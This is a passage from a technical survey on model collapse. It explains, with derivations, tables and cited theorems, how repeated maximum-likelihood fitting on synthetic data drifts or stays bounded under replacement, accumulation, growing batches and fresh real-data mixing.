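|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 6.2 | 0.37 | 0.133 |
| 500 | 5.00 | 20,000 | 0.007 | 0.209 |

Biologists have studied the coin loop for about a century as the Wright-Fisher model of genetic drift. In a population of fixed size, each generation inherits a random sample of the previous generation's genes, and rare variants die out by chance even if they are harmless. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares this to rare surnames vanishing from small villages. Riis applies the Wright-Fisher model to word frequencies. A word's expected share of the text stays constant from one round to the next, so words disappear only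 by chance, but a word that disappears cannot return.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) extend the analysis from two outcomes to a whole vocabulary in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* Their model estimates the probability of each next token in one fixed context from the observed frequencies. They define "total collapse" as one token reaching probability 1, and prove that it always happens under replacement. The remaining token is token i with probability pᵢ, its original probability in that context, so the final model is like a single draw from P* repeated forever, as with the coin and the Gaussian.

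Their measure of diversity is the probability that two independent draws from the model differ. On average it shrinks by the factor 1 − 1/n per fit, as θ(1 − θ) does for the coin, so it halves after about 0.69n fits. The time until total collapse is harder to calculate. Seddik and colleagues prove that its average lies between a lower bound of order n and an upper bound of order n². For the 0.3 coin with n = 100, the bounds are about 84 and 4,160 fits. Their simulations, with n between 10 and 400, indicate that the average is close to order n. A standard approximation from population genetics, −2n[p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)], is also proportional to n and gives about 122 fits for the same coin.

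In this model, n is the number of samples in one context, not in the whole corpus. If a phrase appears only about fifty times in a corpus of a billion tokens, then n is about fifty for the word that follows it, and total collapse takes on the order of fifty rounds.

### How long a word survives

Total collapse is the last stage of a long decline, and a vocabulary can lose most of its words well before then. Suresh and colleagues therefore ask how long an individual symbol survives. If it occurs λ times in the original data, the probability that it is still present after k rounds of resampling is at least

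1 − exp(−λ/k).

The bound doesn't contain n because a word with λ occurrences in a corpus of n tokens has probability λ/n in the first model, so the next corpus of n tokens contains λ occurrences on average. Each occurrence leads to an average of one in the next corpus, but sometimes to none or several. The word dies out when a corpus contains no occurrences of it.

By this bound, a word that occurs 100 times has a more than 99.99 percent chance of surviving ten rounds, at least a 63 percent chance of surviving a hundred, and at least a 9.5 percent chance of surviving a thousand. A word that occurs once has a 37 percent chance of disappearing in the first resampling, and the bound gives it at least a 9.5 percent chance of surviving ten rounds. A sharper bound in the same paper replaces 1/k with a number calculated by repeating a simple formula k times, which raises the 9.5 percent to about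 16 percent. The sharper bound is nearly exact for rare words.

Suresh and colleagues tested the bound on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, by generating a million tokens in each round. The number of surviving distinct symbols closely matched the prediction, even for models that take preceding words into account, which the theorem doesn't cover. The team objects that Seddik and colleagues' results only guarantee total collapse, which takes on the order of a million rounds at this corpus size. The two sets of results are compatible, because the speed of collapse depends on what someone wants to preserve. In the same random process, words that occur once disappear within a few rounds, words that occur a hundred times disappear over hundreds of rounds, and it takes about a million rounds for only one word to remain.

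*First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* (2025) derives a formula for the distribution of the time until the first outcome vanishes. The formula depends only on the sample size, the number of outcomes and their starting probabilities. In a test with models trained to predict the next state of a Markov chain, the first extinction came after 311 rounds on average, and the observed times matched the formula. The paper concludes that the formula applies regardless of the model used.

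Gilestro's experiments suggest that this is overstated. Two networks that generated sequences lost diversity more slowly than the Wright-Fisher model predicts, because they gave some probability to items absent from their training data. An item that misses one batch can therefore return in a later one. An image generator lost diversity faster than the model predicts. It concentrated probability on its most common kinds of output, and went from thirty kinds to one within fifteen rounds. The frequency-counting model is a useful reference point, but a real network adds its own bias to the sampling noise.

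### Many samples or many rounds

In the three examples, a good fit after T rounds requires n to be large compared with T. The order in which n and T go to infinity therefore matters. For the Gaussian mean,

lim(T→∞) lim(n→∞) T/n = 0, but lim(n→∞) lim(T→∞) T/n = ∞.

After infinitely many rounds at a fixed batch size, increasing n cannot reverse the effect. The limits for the variance are also 0 and infinity, and for the 0.3 coin they are 0 and 0.21. The estimates are consistent in n at every fixed round, but not in t at any fixed n.

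If T and n grow together, the result can be anything in between. If T = cn for some constant c, the expected squared error is c for the Gaussian mean, approaches (e²ᶜ − 1)σ⁴ for the variance, and approaches θ*(1 − θ*)(1 − e⁻ᶜ) for the coin.

With a billion samples per round, the ratio T/n after ten rounds is one in a hundred million. That is safe for a quantity that all the samples help to estimate, such as the overall share of a common word. For a word that occurs five times in the corpus, the relevant ratio is k/λ, which is 2 after ten rounds. Error also depends on the number of parameters. In Ott's regression, the total error after many rounds is roughly d·T/m, so a model with nearly as many coefficients as examples deteriorates quickly, however large both numbers are.

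### Growing the batches

Nothing forces a developer to use the same n in every round. Let nₜ be the number of synthetic samples that the model of round t − 1 produces for round t. For the Gaussian mean, the errors then add up to

1/n + 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + …

If this sum is finite, the error stays bounded. When the batches double, so that nₜ = 2ᵗn, the sum is 1/n + 1/(2n) + 1/(4n) + …, which equals 2/n. Training endlessly on synthetic data then at most doubles the squared error of the first fit to real data. With 100 real samples, the squared error never exceeds 0.02. It also tends to zero as n grows, however many rounds have passed, so the order of the limits no longer matters.

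The extra samples make each model a more accurate copy of its predecessor but add no information about θ*. Even with infinitely large batches, the error would remain at 1/n, the error of the first fit.

With doubling, the batch contains about 105 million samples by round 20, but slower growth can also keep the total error bounded. With nₜ = t²n, the batch in round 20 has 40,000 samples, and the total error approaches about 2.6/n. More generally, the total error stays bounded when nₜ = t¹⁺ˢn for any s > 0. If nₜ grows only in direct proportion to t, the total error grows without limit, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite.

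At the borderline between success and failure, that sum grows extremely slowly. With nₜ = tn, the error after a thousand fits is only about 8.5/n. With nₜ = t¹·¹n, the sum converges and the error approaches 11.6/n, a level that linear growth takes about 22,000 fits to exceed. For any number of generations that a developer could train, the total number of samples matters more than whether the infinite sum converges.

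The same condition determines what happens in the other two examples. For Gaussians with the corrected variance estimate, Ott proves that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 if the sum of 1/nₜ is infinite, and stays above zero with positive probability if the sum is finite. This corrects a claim by Alemohammad and colleagues that the variance vanishes however fast the batches grow. For the coin, each fit multiplies the average of θ(1 − θ) by 1 − 1/nₜ, and the product of these factors stays above zero exactly when the sum is finite. If the loop starts with ten tosses and doubles the number each round, the average of θ(1 − θ) stays above about 81 percent of its original value. Some runs still get stuck, including the 2.8 percent in which the first ten tosses of the 0.3 coin show no heads.

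*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng) proves a general version. Growing the sample size as t¹⁺ˢ prevents collapse whenever the estimator is unbiased and its error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n or faster, uniformly over the whole family. Uniformity is a stronger requirement than identifiability or consistency. It matters because repeated training may move the model to any part of the family, and an estimator that needs far more data in some regions than in others could fail there. In the paper's simulations with Gaussian, exponential and gamma distributions, the error kept growing over 2,000 rounds with a constant 100 samples per round, but leveled off when the sample size grew as t¹·¹.

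Biased estimators need the sample size to grow faster. Random errors partly cancel, so after T rounds with errors of typical size e, the total is about e√T. Biases in a constant direction add up to T times the bias. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two ways of estimating a Gaussian mean from 200 synthetic samples. One discards half of the samples and averages the rest. The other averages all 200 and then adds 1/√200, about 0.07. Both have an expected squared error of 0.01 after one round. After a hundred rounds, the error is 1 for the first and 50.5 for the second.

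Suppose that the bias shrinks with the sample size as n^(−ρ), and that the batches grow as tᵃ. The bias in round t is then proportional to t^(−aρ), and the sum of these terms is finite only if aρ > 1, or a > 1/ρ. The second estimator has a bias of order 1/√n, so ρ is 1/2 and the batches must grow faster than t². At any slower rate, the estimate drifts away from θ* with a probability that tends to 1.

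Ordinary maximum likelihood is usually much less biased than this. For the rate parameter θ of an exponential distribution, the bias is θ/(n − 1), so ρ is 1, and it is enough for the batches to grow slightly faster than t, as for an unbiased estimator. But if the bias doesn't shrink with the sample size, as with the coin-fitter that always returns 99 percent of the true probability, the estimates drift however fast the batches grow.

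## Keeping all earlier data: when repeated maximum likelihood stays near the truth

Under replacement, the error stays bounded only if the batches keep growing. Accumulation can keep it bounded with batches of constant size. Each new batch is added to all the earlier ones, so it makes up a smaller share of the training data than the previous batch did when it was added, and its sampling error has less effect.

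For a Gaussian with unknown mean and variance 1, the effect is easy to calculate. In round t, the estimate θₜ is the average of t + 1 batches of n samples. The first t batches have the average θₜ₋₁. The newest one comes from the model with mean θₜ₋₁, so its own average is θₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where the sampling error εₜ has variance 1/n. Averaging all the batches gives

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + εₜ/(t + 1).

The sampling error of the real data counts in full, that of the first synthetic batch counts half, that of the next batch a third, and so on. After T fits, the expected squared error is

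(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²)/n.

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. With 100 samples per round, the typical error is 0.1 after the first fit and 0.128 after a hundred fits. If each round's data replaced the earlier data, the typical error after a hundred fits would be 1.

Keeping all earlier data also helps in the coin example. If the original ten tosses include a head and a tail, both stay in the data, so the estimate can never get stuck at 0 or 1. With ten tosses per round, the expected squared error for the 0.3 coin starts at 0.021 and levels off at about 0.033, whereas under replacement it climbs to 0.21.

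The larger training set doesn't fully explain the improvement. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a scheme that discards the old data each round and trains on a purely synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one. This is replacement with batches that grow in proportion to t, so the squared error still grows without limit, though very slowly. Each round adds an error with variance 1/((t + 1)n). Under accumulation, that variance is 1/((t + 1)²n), because only one batch is new and the others keep the sampling errors they already had.

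### The same factor in other families

Gerstgrasser and colleagues first proved the bound of π²/6 for the linear regression loop described earlier. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended it to exponential families, a large class that includes the Gaussian, binomial, Poisson and gamma distributions as well as logistic regression. As the number of samples per round goes to infinity, the variance of the estimate after T fits approaches a fixed multiple of its value after the first fit. The multiple is T under replacement and 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/T², which stays below π²/6, under accumulation. The expected Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution grows by the same factors. The accumulating model is therefore always at least as accurate as a model fitted to about 61 percent of the real sample.

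This result assumes that the number of rounds stays fixed while n grows. As Barzilai and Shamir point out, the share of real data, 1/T, then stays fixed too. A developer with a given n cannot use the result to work out how many rounds are safe.

Dey and Donoho also simulated a scheme that takes less compute, in which each round trains on n samples picked at random from all the data accumulated so far. Over 100 rounds, the variance seemed to level off at a value above π²/6 times the initial one, but they couldn't tell whether it was still growing slowly. For the Gaussian mean, a calculation like the one above shows that it does level off. Each round, the pool's average moves by the error of the new batch plus the error of the subsample used to train the model that generated the batch, both divided by t + 1. Adding up the variances, including that of the last subsample's error, gives a limit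 of π²/2 − 2, or about 2.93, times 1/n when n is large.

The expected squared error of the Gaussian mean under all four schemes, as a multiple of 1/n, is:

| Number of fits | Replacement | Synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one | Accumulation | n samples from the accumulated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 2.90 |
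| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.64 | 2.93 |

### A theorem for general families

Barzilai and Shamir prove a bound that applies to a given n and T, not just in the limit, and that doesn't require an exponential family. It has four main assumptions:

- Different parameters give different distributions, so the family is identifiable. The true parameter θ* also needs some room around it inside the parameter set.
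- All members of the family give positive density to the same outcomes.
- The log-likelihood log p_θ(x) has three continuous derivatives in θ. Near θ*, its second and third derivatives stay below fixed constants for every x, and its first derivative rarely takes extreme values (its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's).
- Near θ*, the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix is at least some λ₀ > 0. Every small change of the parameters therefore has a noticeable effect on the distribution.

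The coin meets all of these conditions if θ can be any number strictly between 0 and 1, since either endpoint would give one face probability zero. A Gaussian with unknown variance narrowly fails because its log-likelihood depends on squared observations, which have heavier tails than the conditions allow. Barzilai and Shamir think weaker conditions would suffice, and they expect neural networks to meet most of the current ones at least approximately.

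Let d be the number of parameters and δ the probability of failure that a developer is willing to accept. The theorem requires

n ≥ c (log T + 1)² log²(7dT/δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate θ after T fits then satisfies

‖θ − θ*‖ ≤ C √(log(4d/δ)/n).

The constants c and C depend on the bounds in the assumptions but not on n or T. The same conditions keep the Kullback-Leibler divergence from P* below a constant times log(4d/δ)/n.

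The bound on the error doesn't contain T, the number of rounds. After a million rounds, only one sample in a million is real, but the bound is the same as after ten. The number of rounds affects only the required sample size n, and only through logarithms. For a model with one parameter and δ = 0.05, going from a thousand rounds to a million raises the required n about ninefold.

When the likelihood has several stationary points, where its slope is zero, the theorem uses the one closest to the previous estimate, or to θ* in the first round. In large samples this is usually also the highest point of the likelihood, but not always. For example, the Gaussian family in which θ = 1000 is almost indistinguishable from θ = 0 satisfies every assumption at θ* = 0, yet ordinary maximum likelihood picks a distant parameter in about half of all first fits. The assumptions guarantee a good solution near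 θ* in every round, but a search over the whole parameter set may not find it.

### Why the steps add up to so little

The proof generalises the calculation for the Gaussian mean. When the batch Sₜ arrives, the current estimate θₜ₋₁ is a stationary point for all the earlier data, so their log-likelihood has slope zero there. The only slope comes from the new batch. Call it gₜ, the average of ∇log p_θ(x) over the samples in Sₜ, taken at θ = θₜ₋₁. The curvature, on the other hand, comes from all t + 1 batches, and each contributes about I(θ*). Dividing the slope by the curvature gives the approximate distance to the new maximum:

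θₜ − θₜ₋₁ ≈ I(θ*)⁻¹ gₜ/(t + 1).

The lower bound on the eigenvalues of I(θ*) is necessary because the inverse of an eigenvalue close to zero would turn a small slope into a large step.

The steps also have no systematic direction. For any θ, the gradient ∇log p_θ(x) averages to zero over data from P_θ. The model with parameter θₜ₋₁ produced the batch Sₜ, and gₜ is the gradient at that same parameter, so gₜ has expected value zero given the earlier batches. A sum of such steps is called a martingale. Its steps are uncorrelated, so the variance of the total is the sum of the separate variances. With weights of 1/(t + 1), these variances shrink as 1/(t + 1)², and their sum is at most (π²/6) · C/n for some constant C.

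Adding the lengths of the steps would give a much looser bound, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … reaches about 14.4 after a million rounds. The steps partly cancel, so the typical total is only about 1.28 (the square root of 1.645) times the first step.

Approximating the actual curvature by (t + 1)I(θ*) leaves an error in each round. These errors depend on the same data as the slopes, so they need not average to zero and can accumulate. The bounds on the derivatives keep each error to roughly 1/((t + 1)n), apart from logarithms, so the total grows with log T. The requirement on n keeps this total below 1/√n. Since the bounds hold only near θ*, the proof proceeds one round at a time and checks that no estimate has left that region.

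### An error that stays bounded but never vanishes

The theorem establishes consistency in n. As Turgeman and Tirer (2026) observe in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, it does not establish consistency in t, and for a fixed n it stops applying once T is large enough. For Gaussian data, their own analysis covers any sample size and any number of rounds.

Their loop starts with n real samples, and every round adds a batch of any size. If all the added data are synthetic, the expected squared error of the estimated mean is always between one and two times its value after the first fit.

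When the variance is known, the upper limit has a short proof. Suppose the pool contains N samples and b new ones arrive. The pool's average moves by b/(N + b) times the new batch's sampling error, which has variance 1/b. The expected squared error therefore grows by b/(N + b)², which is less than 1/N − 1/(N + b). When these differences are summed over all batches, everything cancels except the first and last terms, leaving less than 1/n. The first fit contributes another 1/n, so the total stays below 2/n. Equal batches give 1.645/n. The total comes closest to 2/n when synthetic samples are added one at a time and n is large.

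The lower limit holds because each synthetic batch adds variance, so on average the most accurate model in the loop is the one fitted to the real data alone. In a simulation with 20 real samples and synthetic batches of 10, Turgeman and Tirer found that the squared error rose by 74 percent and then stayed level for the rest of the 100,000 rounds.

Keeping all earlier data also preserves the spread of the distribution. The average of the estimated covariance matrix never falls below 1 − 2/n times the true one, which is 98 percent for n = 100. If new data replace the earlier data instead, the variance goes to zero in almost every run.

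Each run's estimate eventually converges. In the example with equal batches, all the steps after round t have a combined variance of only about 1/(tn). But the limit varies from run to run and is almost never exactly θ*. The original sample remains in the training set, but maximum likelihood gives every sample the same weight, so the synthetic samples dilute its information without destroying it. A developer who could recognise the synthetic samples would do best to discard them all, which would bring the error back to 1/n. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the error goes to zero only if new real data keep arriving in sufficient amounts.

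### A consistent method that fails in the second fit

The theorem's assumptions are much stronger than consistency on real data. Barzilai and Shamir prove that consistency alone is not enough by giving two consistent families in which the accumulating loop still collapses. They measure the distance between distributions by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In both families, P* is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

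Members of one family have a parameter α, between 0 and 1/4, and a position μ, between 2 and 3. Each member is a mixture of four parts:

- with probability 1/2, a number spread evenly between 0 and 1
- with probability (1 − α)/2, a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 − 2α
- with probability α/4, a number spread evenly between 2 and 3
- with probability α/4, a number from a short interval that starts at μ

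If α = 0, this distribution is P*. Otherwise, its total variation distance from P* is exactly α. The short interval is 1/39 wide when α is at most 1/10. For larger α, it is only about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ wide in the version built for ten samples per round, so the density there is very high.

In the first fit, all n samples are between 0 and 1. Raising α slightly moves probability into the range from 0 to 1 − 2α, which increases the density at every sample in that range. The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore usually the α at which 1 − 2α equals the largest sample. That sample is typically about 1/n below 1, so α is about 1/(2n). With a thousand samples, the distance from P* is only about 0.0005.

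However, the fitted model can now produce numbers between 2 and 3, which P* never does. Each sample falls there with probability α/2, or about 1/(4n), so in roughly one run out of five, at least one of the n synthetic samples does.

That single sample ruins the second fit. Maximum likelihood can choose an α above 1/10 and put the narrow interval right on the stray sample. The density there is so enormous that it outweighs the loss at all the other 2n − 1 samples combined. The distance from P* is now more than 0.1, which for a thousand samples is about 200 times what it was one round earlier, and half of the training data are still real. (The proof in the paper gives a slightly weaker bound of 1/16.)

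This family depends on n because the narrow interval must be narrow enough to outweigh n samples. The same family would be safe with far more samples per round, which is why maximum likelihood is consistent for it.

### Collapse at every sample size

The other construction is a single family that works for every n and contains two types of distribution. The first type resembles a staircase. Each draw starts on step 0. On step j, it stops with probability 1 − αⱼ and returns a number chosen uniformly between j and j + 1 − 2αⱼ. Otherwise, it moves up to step j + 1 and repeats. P* is the staircase with α₀ = 0, so every draw stops on step 0. The second type spreads half of its probability uniformly between 0 and some whole number J and puts the other half in a narrow spike near J. The spike narrows extremely fast as J increases.

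The first fit again makes α₀ about 1/(2n). The next n samples therefore include, on average, about half a sample above 1, whatever n is. Within a few rounds, a sample lands on step 1. The next fit then makes α₁ positive, so later samples can reach step 2. This α₁ is usually not small, because it depends on the positions of only a few samples. The number of rounds needed to climb each further step therefore hardly depends on n.

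Eventually a sample reaches a step so high that the spike there can outweigh all the other data. Maximum likelihood then selects a spiked distribution instead of a staircase, and the total variation distance between this distribution and P* is at least 3/8.

When n is larger, the samples have to climb higher, because it takes a taller spike to outweigh more data. But whoever designs the family chooses how fast the spikes narrow, and can make how high the samples must climb grow as slowly as desired with n. For example, the number of rounds before collapse may be at most a constant times log log n, which is about 3 for a billion samples and 5.4 for 10¹⁰⁰.

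When training uses only real data, enough samples always outweigh the spikes, because each member of the family has a highest step that its samples can reach, and the spikes up to that step have limited heights. The loop fails because each fitted model can produce samples at a slightly higher step than the distribution behind its training data can.

### The missing property

In both constructions, one observation among thousands changes the fitted distribution drastically. Barzilai and Shamir consider this lack of smoothness the main difference from their theorem. They think a counterexample without it is unlikely, though they have not proved this.

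The counterexamples also violate other assumptions. In the family with the narrow interval, μ has no effect when α = 0, so the family is not strictly identifiable, and its members do not all give positive density to the same outcomes. Neither violation seems to cause the failure. Redner's quotient treats the duplicate parameters as a single point. Mixing a share of 1/n² of the uniform distribution between 0 and 3 into each member would give them all the same possible outcomes, but the real data would still contain no number above 1 in most runs, and the second fit would fail about as often as before.

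Consistency also lacks the uniformity that Xu and colleagues require for growing batches, because the sample size needed for maximum likelihood may differ enormously between neighbouring parameters. With the narrow interval, n samples are plenty if α = 0 but too few if α = 1/(2n), although the two distributions are almost the same. A single round takes the developer from the first value of α to the second. Smoothness prevents such jumps because, near θ*, an ordinary observation can then move the estimate only by an amount of order 1/n.

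*A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a related property called recursive stability. It compares the results of running the whole loop on two real datasets that differ in one example. The generative model is recursively stable if, for every such pair, its outputs after i rounds differ by at most a small amount γ, measured by total variation or another distance. The family with the narrow interval fails this test even before any synthetic data are added, because replacing one real sample with the number 2.5 makes α jump above 1/10.

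Recursive stability limits the effect of one disturbance, but it doesn't prevent drift on its own because the loop adds a new disturbance in every round. In the Gaussian loop under replacement, increasing one real sample by 1 while keeping the random noise the same raises every estimate by exactly 1/n, so the effect never grows. The expected squared error still increases as T/n.

Fu and colleagues therefore also require that a fixed share r of every training set comes from the original real data. Their main theorem bounds the gap between a learner's error on its training data and its error on the real distribution. If each round shifts the distribution by a total variation distance of d, the bound on the accumulated shift is proportional to

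d (1 − (1 − r)ⁱ)/r.

The accumulated shift never exceeds d/r, so if 10 percent of the data is real, it stays within about ten times the shift from a single round. As r goes to zero, the accumulated shift approaches i times d, and the errors add up round after round.

They also examine transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in a setting called in-context learning. The network's weights stay fixed, and it labels new inputs by following the examples in its prompt. Its labels then become examples for the next round. For a transformer with L layers, the stability bound is proportional to

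(1 − r)ⁱ B^((i+1)L)/(2n + 1),

where B depends on the size of the attention weights, which govern how the network combines the parts of its prompt. To keep this from growing with i, r has to be about 1 − B^(−L) or more. Fu and colleagues emphasise that a constant share of real data is enough, but the constant can be very close to 1. With six layers, a depth they cite as typical of studies in this area, and attention weights of norm 0.1, B is about 1.47 and the real share must be about 90 percent. With a norm of 1, all but about one example in a hundred million would have to be real.

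For accumulation, their bound contains the factor i!, which is already 3.6 million at round ten. It therefore gives no useful guarantee after more than a few rounds unless n is enormous, but it isn't evidence that transformers become unstable when data accumulate. Barzilai and Shamir need n to grow only with powers of log T, but they assume a smooth likelihood, which isn't part of the definition of recursive stability.

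### Ranking with thousands of parameters

The constants in the theorem for general families depend on the family, so the theorem says little about models whose parameters multiply as the dataset grows. Ranking is a natural test. Jin and Yu (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Entity Ranking under Iterative Synthetic Data Augmentation*, study the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which researchers use to rank sports teams or, from people's votes, language models. Each of m items has a score, and item i beats item j with probability

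e^θᵢ/(e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

An item whose score is higher by 1 wins about 73 percent of the time.

Adding 5 to every score does not change these probabilities, so the scores are not identifiable without a further constraint. Jin and Yu require the scores to sum to zero. The comparisons also have to connect all the items. If two groups of teams never play each other, no number of matches within the groups can show which group is stronger.

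Their loop picks each pair of items with probability p in every round and compares it L times. People make the comparisons in the first round. In later rounds, the last fitted model simulates them, and each fit uses all the comparisons so far. Jin and Yu prove that, with high probability, the largest error in any score stays below a constant times

√(log m/(mpL)).

The bound holds for every round up to a limit that can grow like a power of m. It has the same form as the best possible bound for a single fit to the human comparisons, so the synthetic comparisons worsen the bound by at most a constant factor.

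Because the bound covers every score separately, the loop identifies exactly the top K items if the gap between the Kth score and the next is large enough relative to the error. The theorem requires each item to have on the order of (log m)² opponents per round, whereas log m would be enough to connect the network of items. Jin and Yu attribute the difference to their method of proof.

In this model, unlike in the counterexamples, no single vote, real or simulated, can outweigh all the others, because each comparison contributes a slope of at most 1 for each score. In simulations with 50 items, where each round compared half of all pairs 20 times each, the average error rose during the first few rounds and then levelled off. After 50 rounds, only 2 percent of the comparisons were real, but the average estimated scores still put the top five items in the right order.

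## Adding fresh real data to each round

Accumulation keeps the error bounded, but only new draws from P* can bring it to zero. With fresh mixing at a real share of r, and a current model with parameter θ, each round's training data follow the mixture

Q = r P* + (1 − r) P_θ.

With unlimited data, the next parameter φ is a point where the average log-likelihood under Q has slope zero:

r E_P*[∇log p_φ(X)] + (1 − r) E_Pθ[∇log p_φ(X)] = 0.

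At a fixed point, φ equals θ. The second average is then zero, because ∇log p_θ always averages to zero over data from P_θ, and the equation reduces to r E_P*[∇log p_θ(X)] = 0. Every θ satisfies this if r = 0, but for any r above zero, the only solutions are the values of θ at which the average log-likelihood of the real data has slope zero. For the 0.3 coin, that slope is 0.3/θ − 0.7/(1 − θ), which is zero only at θ = 0.3. The model also no longer gets stuck at θ = 0 or θ = 1. With r = 0.1, for example, a model at 0 trains on a batch in which 3 percent of the tosses are heads.

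Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, prove that with unlimited data such a round never makes the model worse. A short argument shows why. Maximum likelihood chooses the φ that minimises

r K(P*, P_φ) + (1 − r) K(P_θ, P_φ).

If the model is left unchanged, the second term is zero and the objective equals r K(P*, P_θ). The objective is no larger at the chosen φ, and its second term cannot be negative, so K(P*, P_φ) is at most K(P*, P_θ). If the fitted distribution changes, its divergence from P* falls. This argument involves only distributions, so it doesn't require identifiability.

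A loop that never gets worse may still never reach P*. For example, suppose the data are points in the plane, drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1 in each direction and a mean somewhere on a long hairpin curve. The two arms of the hairpin are parallel and one unit apart, and the parameter is the position along the curve. This family is identifiable, and its Fisher information is 1 along both arms. Suppose the true mean is on the lower arm and the model's mean is directly opposite, on the upper arm. If a tenth of each round's data is real (r = 0.1), the mean of the mixture is a tenth of the way down, and the nearest point on the curve is still the model's current mean, so the loop stays there forever. It would cross to the lower arm only if r exceeded one half.

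### The pull towards θ*

Near θ*, the outcome is more favourable. If data come from a nearby parameter a, the average slope of the log-likelihood at φ is about I(θ*)(a − φ). Substituting this into both terms of the equation for φ gives

I(θ*)[rθ* + (1 − r)θ − φ] ≈ 0.

If the Fisher matrix is invertible, the bracket must be zero, and therefore

φ − θ* ≈ (1 − r)(θ − θ*).

Each round multiplies the error by 1 − r. At r = 0.1 the error halves about every 6.6 rounds, and at r = 0.01 about every 69. The formula is exact for the coin. In the family with mean a + b, only the sum moves towards its true value, which is enough for the distribution to converge.

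Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, prove a local stability theorem that also covers families without P*. For them, θ* is the parameter that fits unlimited real data best, and λ is the ratio of synthetic to real data, so λ = (1 − r)/r. They show that θ* is a fixed point for every λ, and that it attracts all sufficiently close starting points if

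λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2.

Here ε is the distance between P* and the best model, α is a lower bound on the curvature of the likelihood at θ*, and L limits how much that curvature changes when the data change. If the family contains P*, then ε = 0 and the condition becomes λ < 1/2, so more than two thirds of the data must be real.

The calculation above needs only r > 0. Bertrand and colleagues' condition is stricter because their proof bounds the factor per round by λ/(1 − λ), while the exact factor when ε = 0 is λ/(1 + λ), which equals 1 − r. They present their condition as sufficient and leave open whether a similar condition is necessary.

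They also emphasise that stability doesn't require fresh data. Their finite-sample theorem covers a developer who reuses one real dataset in every round, and it keeps the parameters in a neighbourhood of θ* that shrinks as the dataset grows. For a Gaussian mean, the size of that neighbourhood is easy to calculate. If the same n real samples return in every round, they pull the estimate towards their own average, which differs from θ*. The expected squared error settles at

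[1 + (1 − r)/(2 − r)]/n,

which is always less than 1.5 times the error of the first fit. Reusing real data is thus slightly better than accumulation with equal batches, where the factor approaches 1.645, but it cannot bring the error to zero.

Bakshi and Chakraborty show that a second dataset cannot improve estimates under any convex loss, however it is used, if it adds no information about P* to the first, as when a known model generates it. For any estimator based on the second dataset, they construct one from the first that is at least as accurate. The new estimator averages the original one over all the synthetic datasets that the model could have produced, which removes the noise from sampling the synthetic data.

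### The error that remains when batches stay the same size

With fresh data but a limited number of samples, two effects compete. Each round shrinks the inherited error and adds a new sampling error. Suppose that every round trains on n samples, a share r of them real on average, and discards all earlier data. For a coin, or for the next token in a fixed context, Bakshi and Chakraborty derive the exact expected squared error:

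Rₜ = R₀ + (1 − 1/n)(1 − r)² Rₜ₋₁.

R₀ is the error of a single fit to n real samples. As the number of rounds grows, the error approaches

R₀/[1 − (1 − 1/n)(1 − r)²].

For r = 0.1 and large n, the error levels off at 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, times R₀. For the 0.3 coin with n = 100, R₀ is 0.0021, so ten real tosses per round keep the error at about 0.011, compared with the 0.21 it would reach without them.

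The limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the estimates are consistent in n even after infinitely many rounds. They are not consistent in t, and no later model is more accurate on average than the first. But if the batches grow without limit, at any speed, and r stays above some positive constant, the error goes to zero. The error still goes to zero when the real share shrinks toward zero, provided that the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is infinite and the batches grow fast enough for the sum of 1/nₜ to be finite. Both conditions hold, for example, if the real share falls as 1/t and the batches grow as t².

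Steady improvement is harder to guarantee than eventual convergence. To ensure that every round lowers the error, Bakshi and Chakraborty's condition requires each batch to be about 1/[r(2 − r)] times as large as the last, which is 5.3 times at r = 0.1.

### How much weight the real samples should get

At r = 0.1, the developer gets only n/10 real samples per round. A fit to those alone would have an error of 10R₀, where R₀ is the error of a fit to n real samples. Adding the synthetic samples nearly halves this, to a limiting error of 5.3R₀, because they carry information from earlier real batches that the developer no longer has.

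He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, study how to make the most of this. They have in mind companies that cannot keep old user data, for example because of California's privacy law. Their method gives the average log-likelihood of the new real samples a weight w, and that of the synthetic samples 1 − w. With k real samples for every synthetic one, so that k = r/(1 − r), the limiting error is

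[w² + (1 − w)²k]/[1 − (1 − w)²]

times that of a fit to one round's real samples. A low w spreads the estimate over the real data of many past rounds, roughly 1/w of them, but it also lets the sampling noise of the synthetic data build up. The best constant weight is

w = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2,

and the limiting factor then equals w itself. With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, w is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio.

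Simply pooling the samples amounts to w = r, which is always too low. Here are the limiting errors for large samples, as multiples of R₀:

| Real share r | Only the round's real samples | Pooling | Best constant weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| 10% | 10 | 5.26 | 2.82 |
| 1% | 100 | 50.3 | 9.56 |

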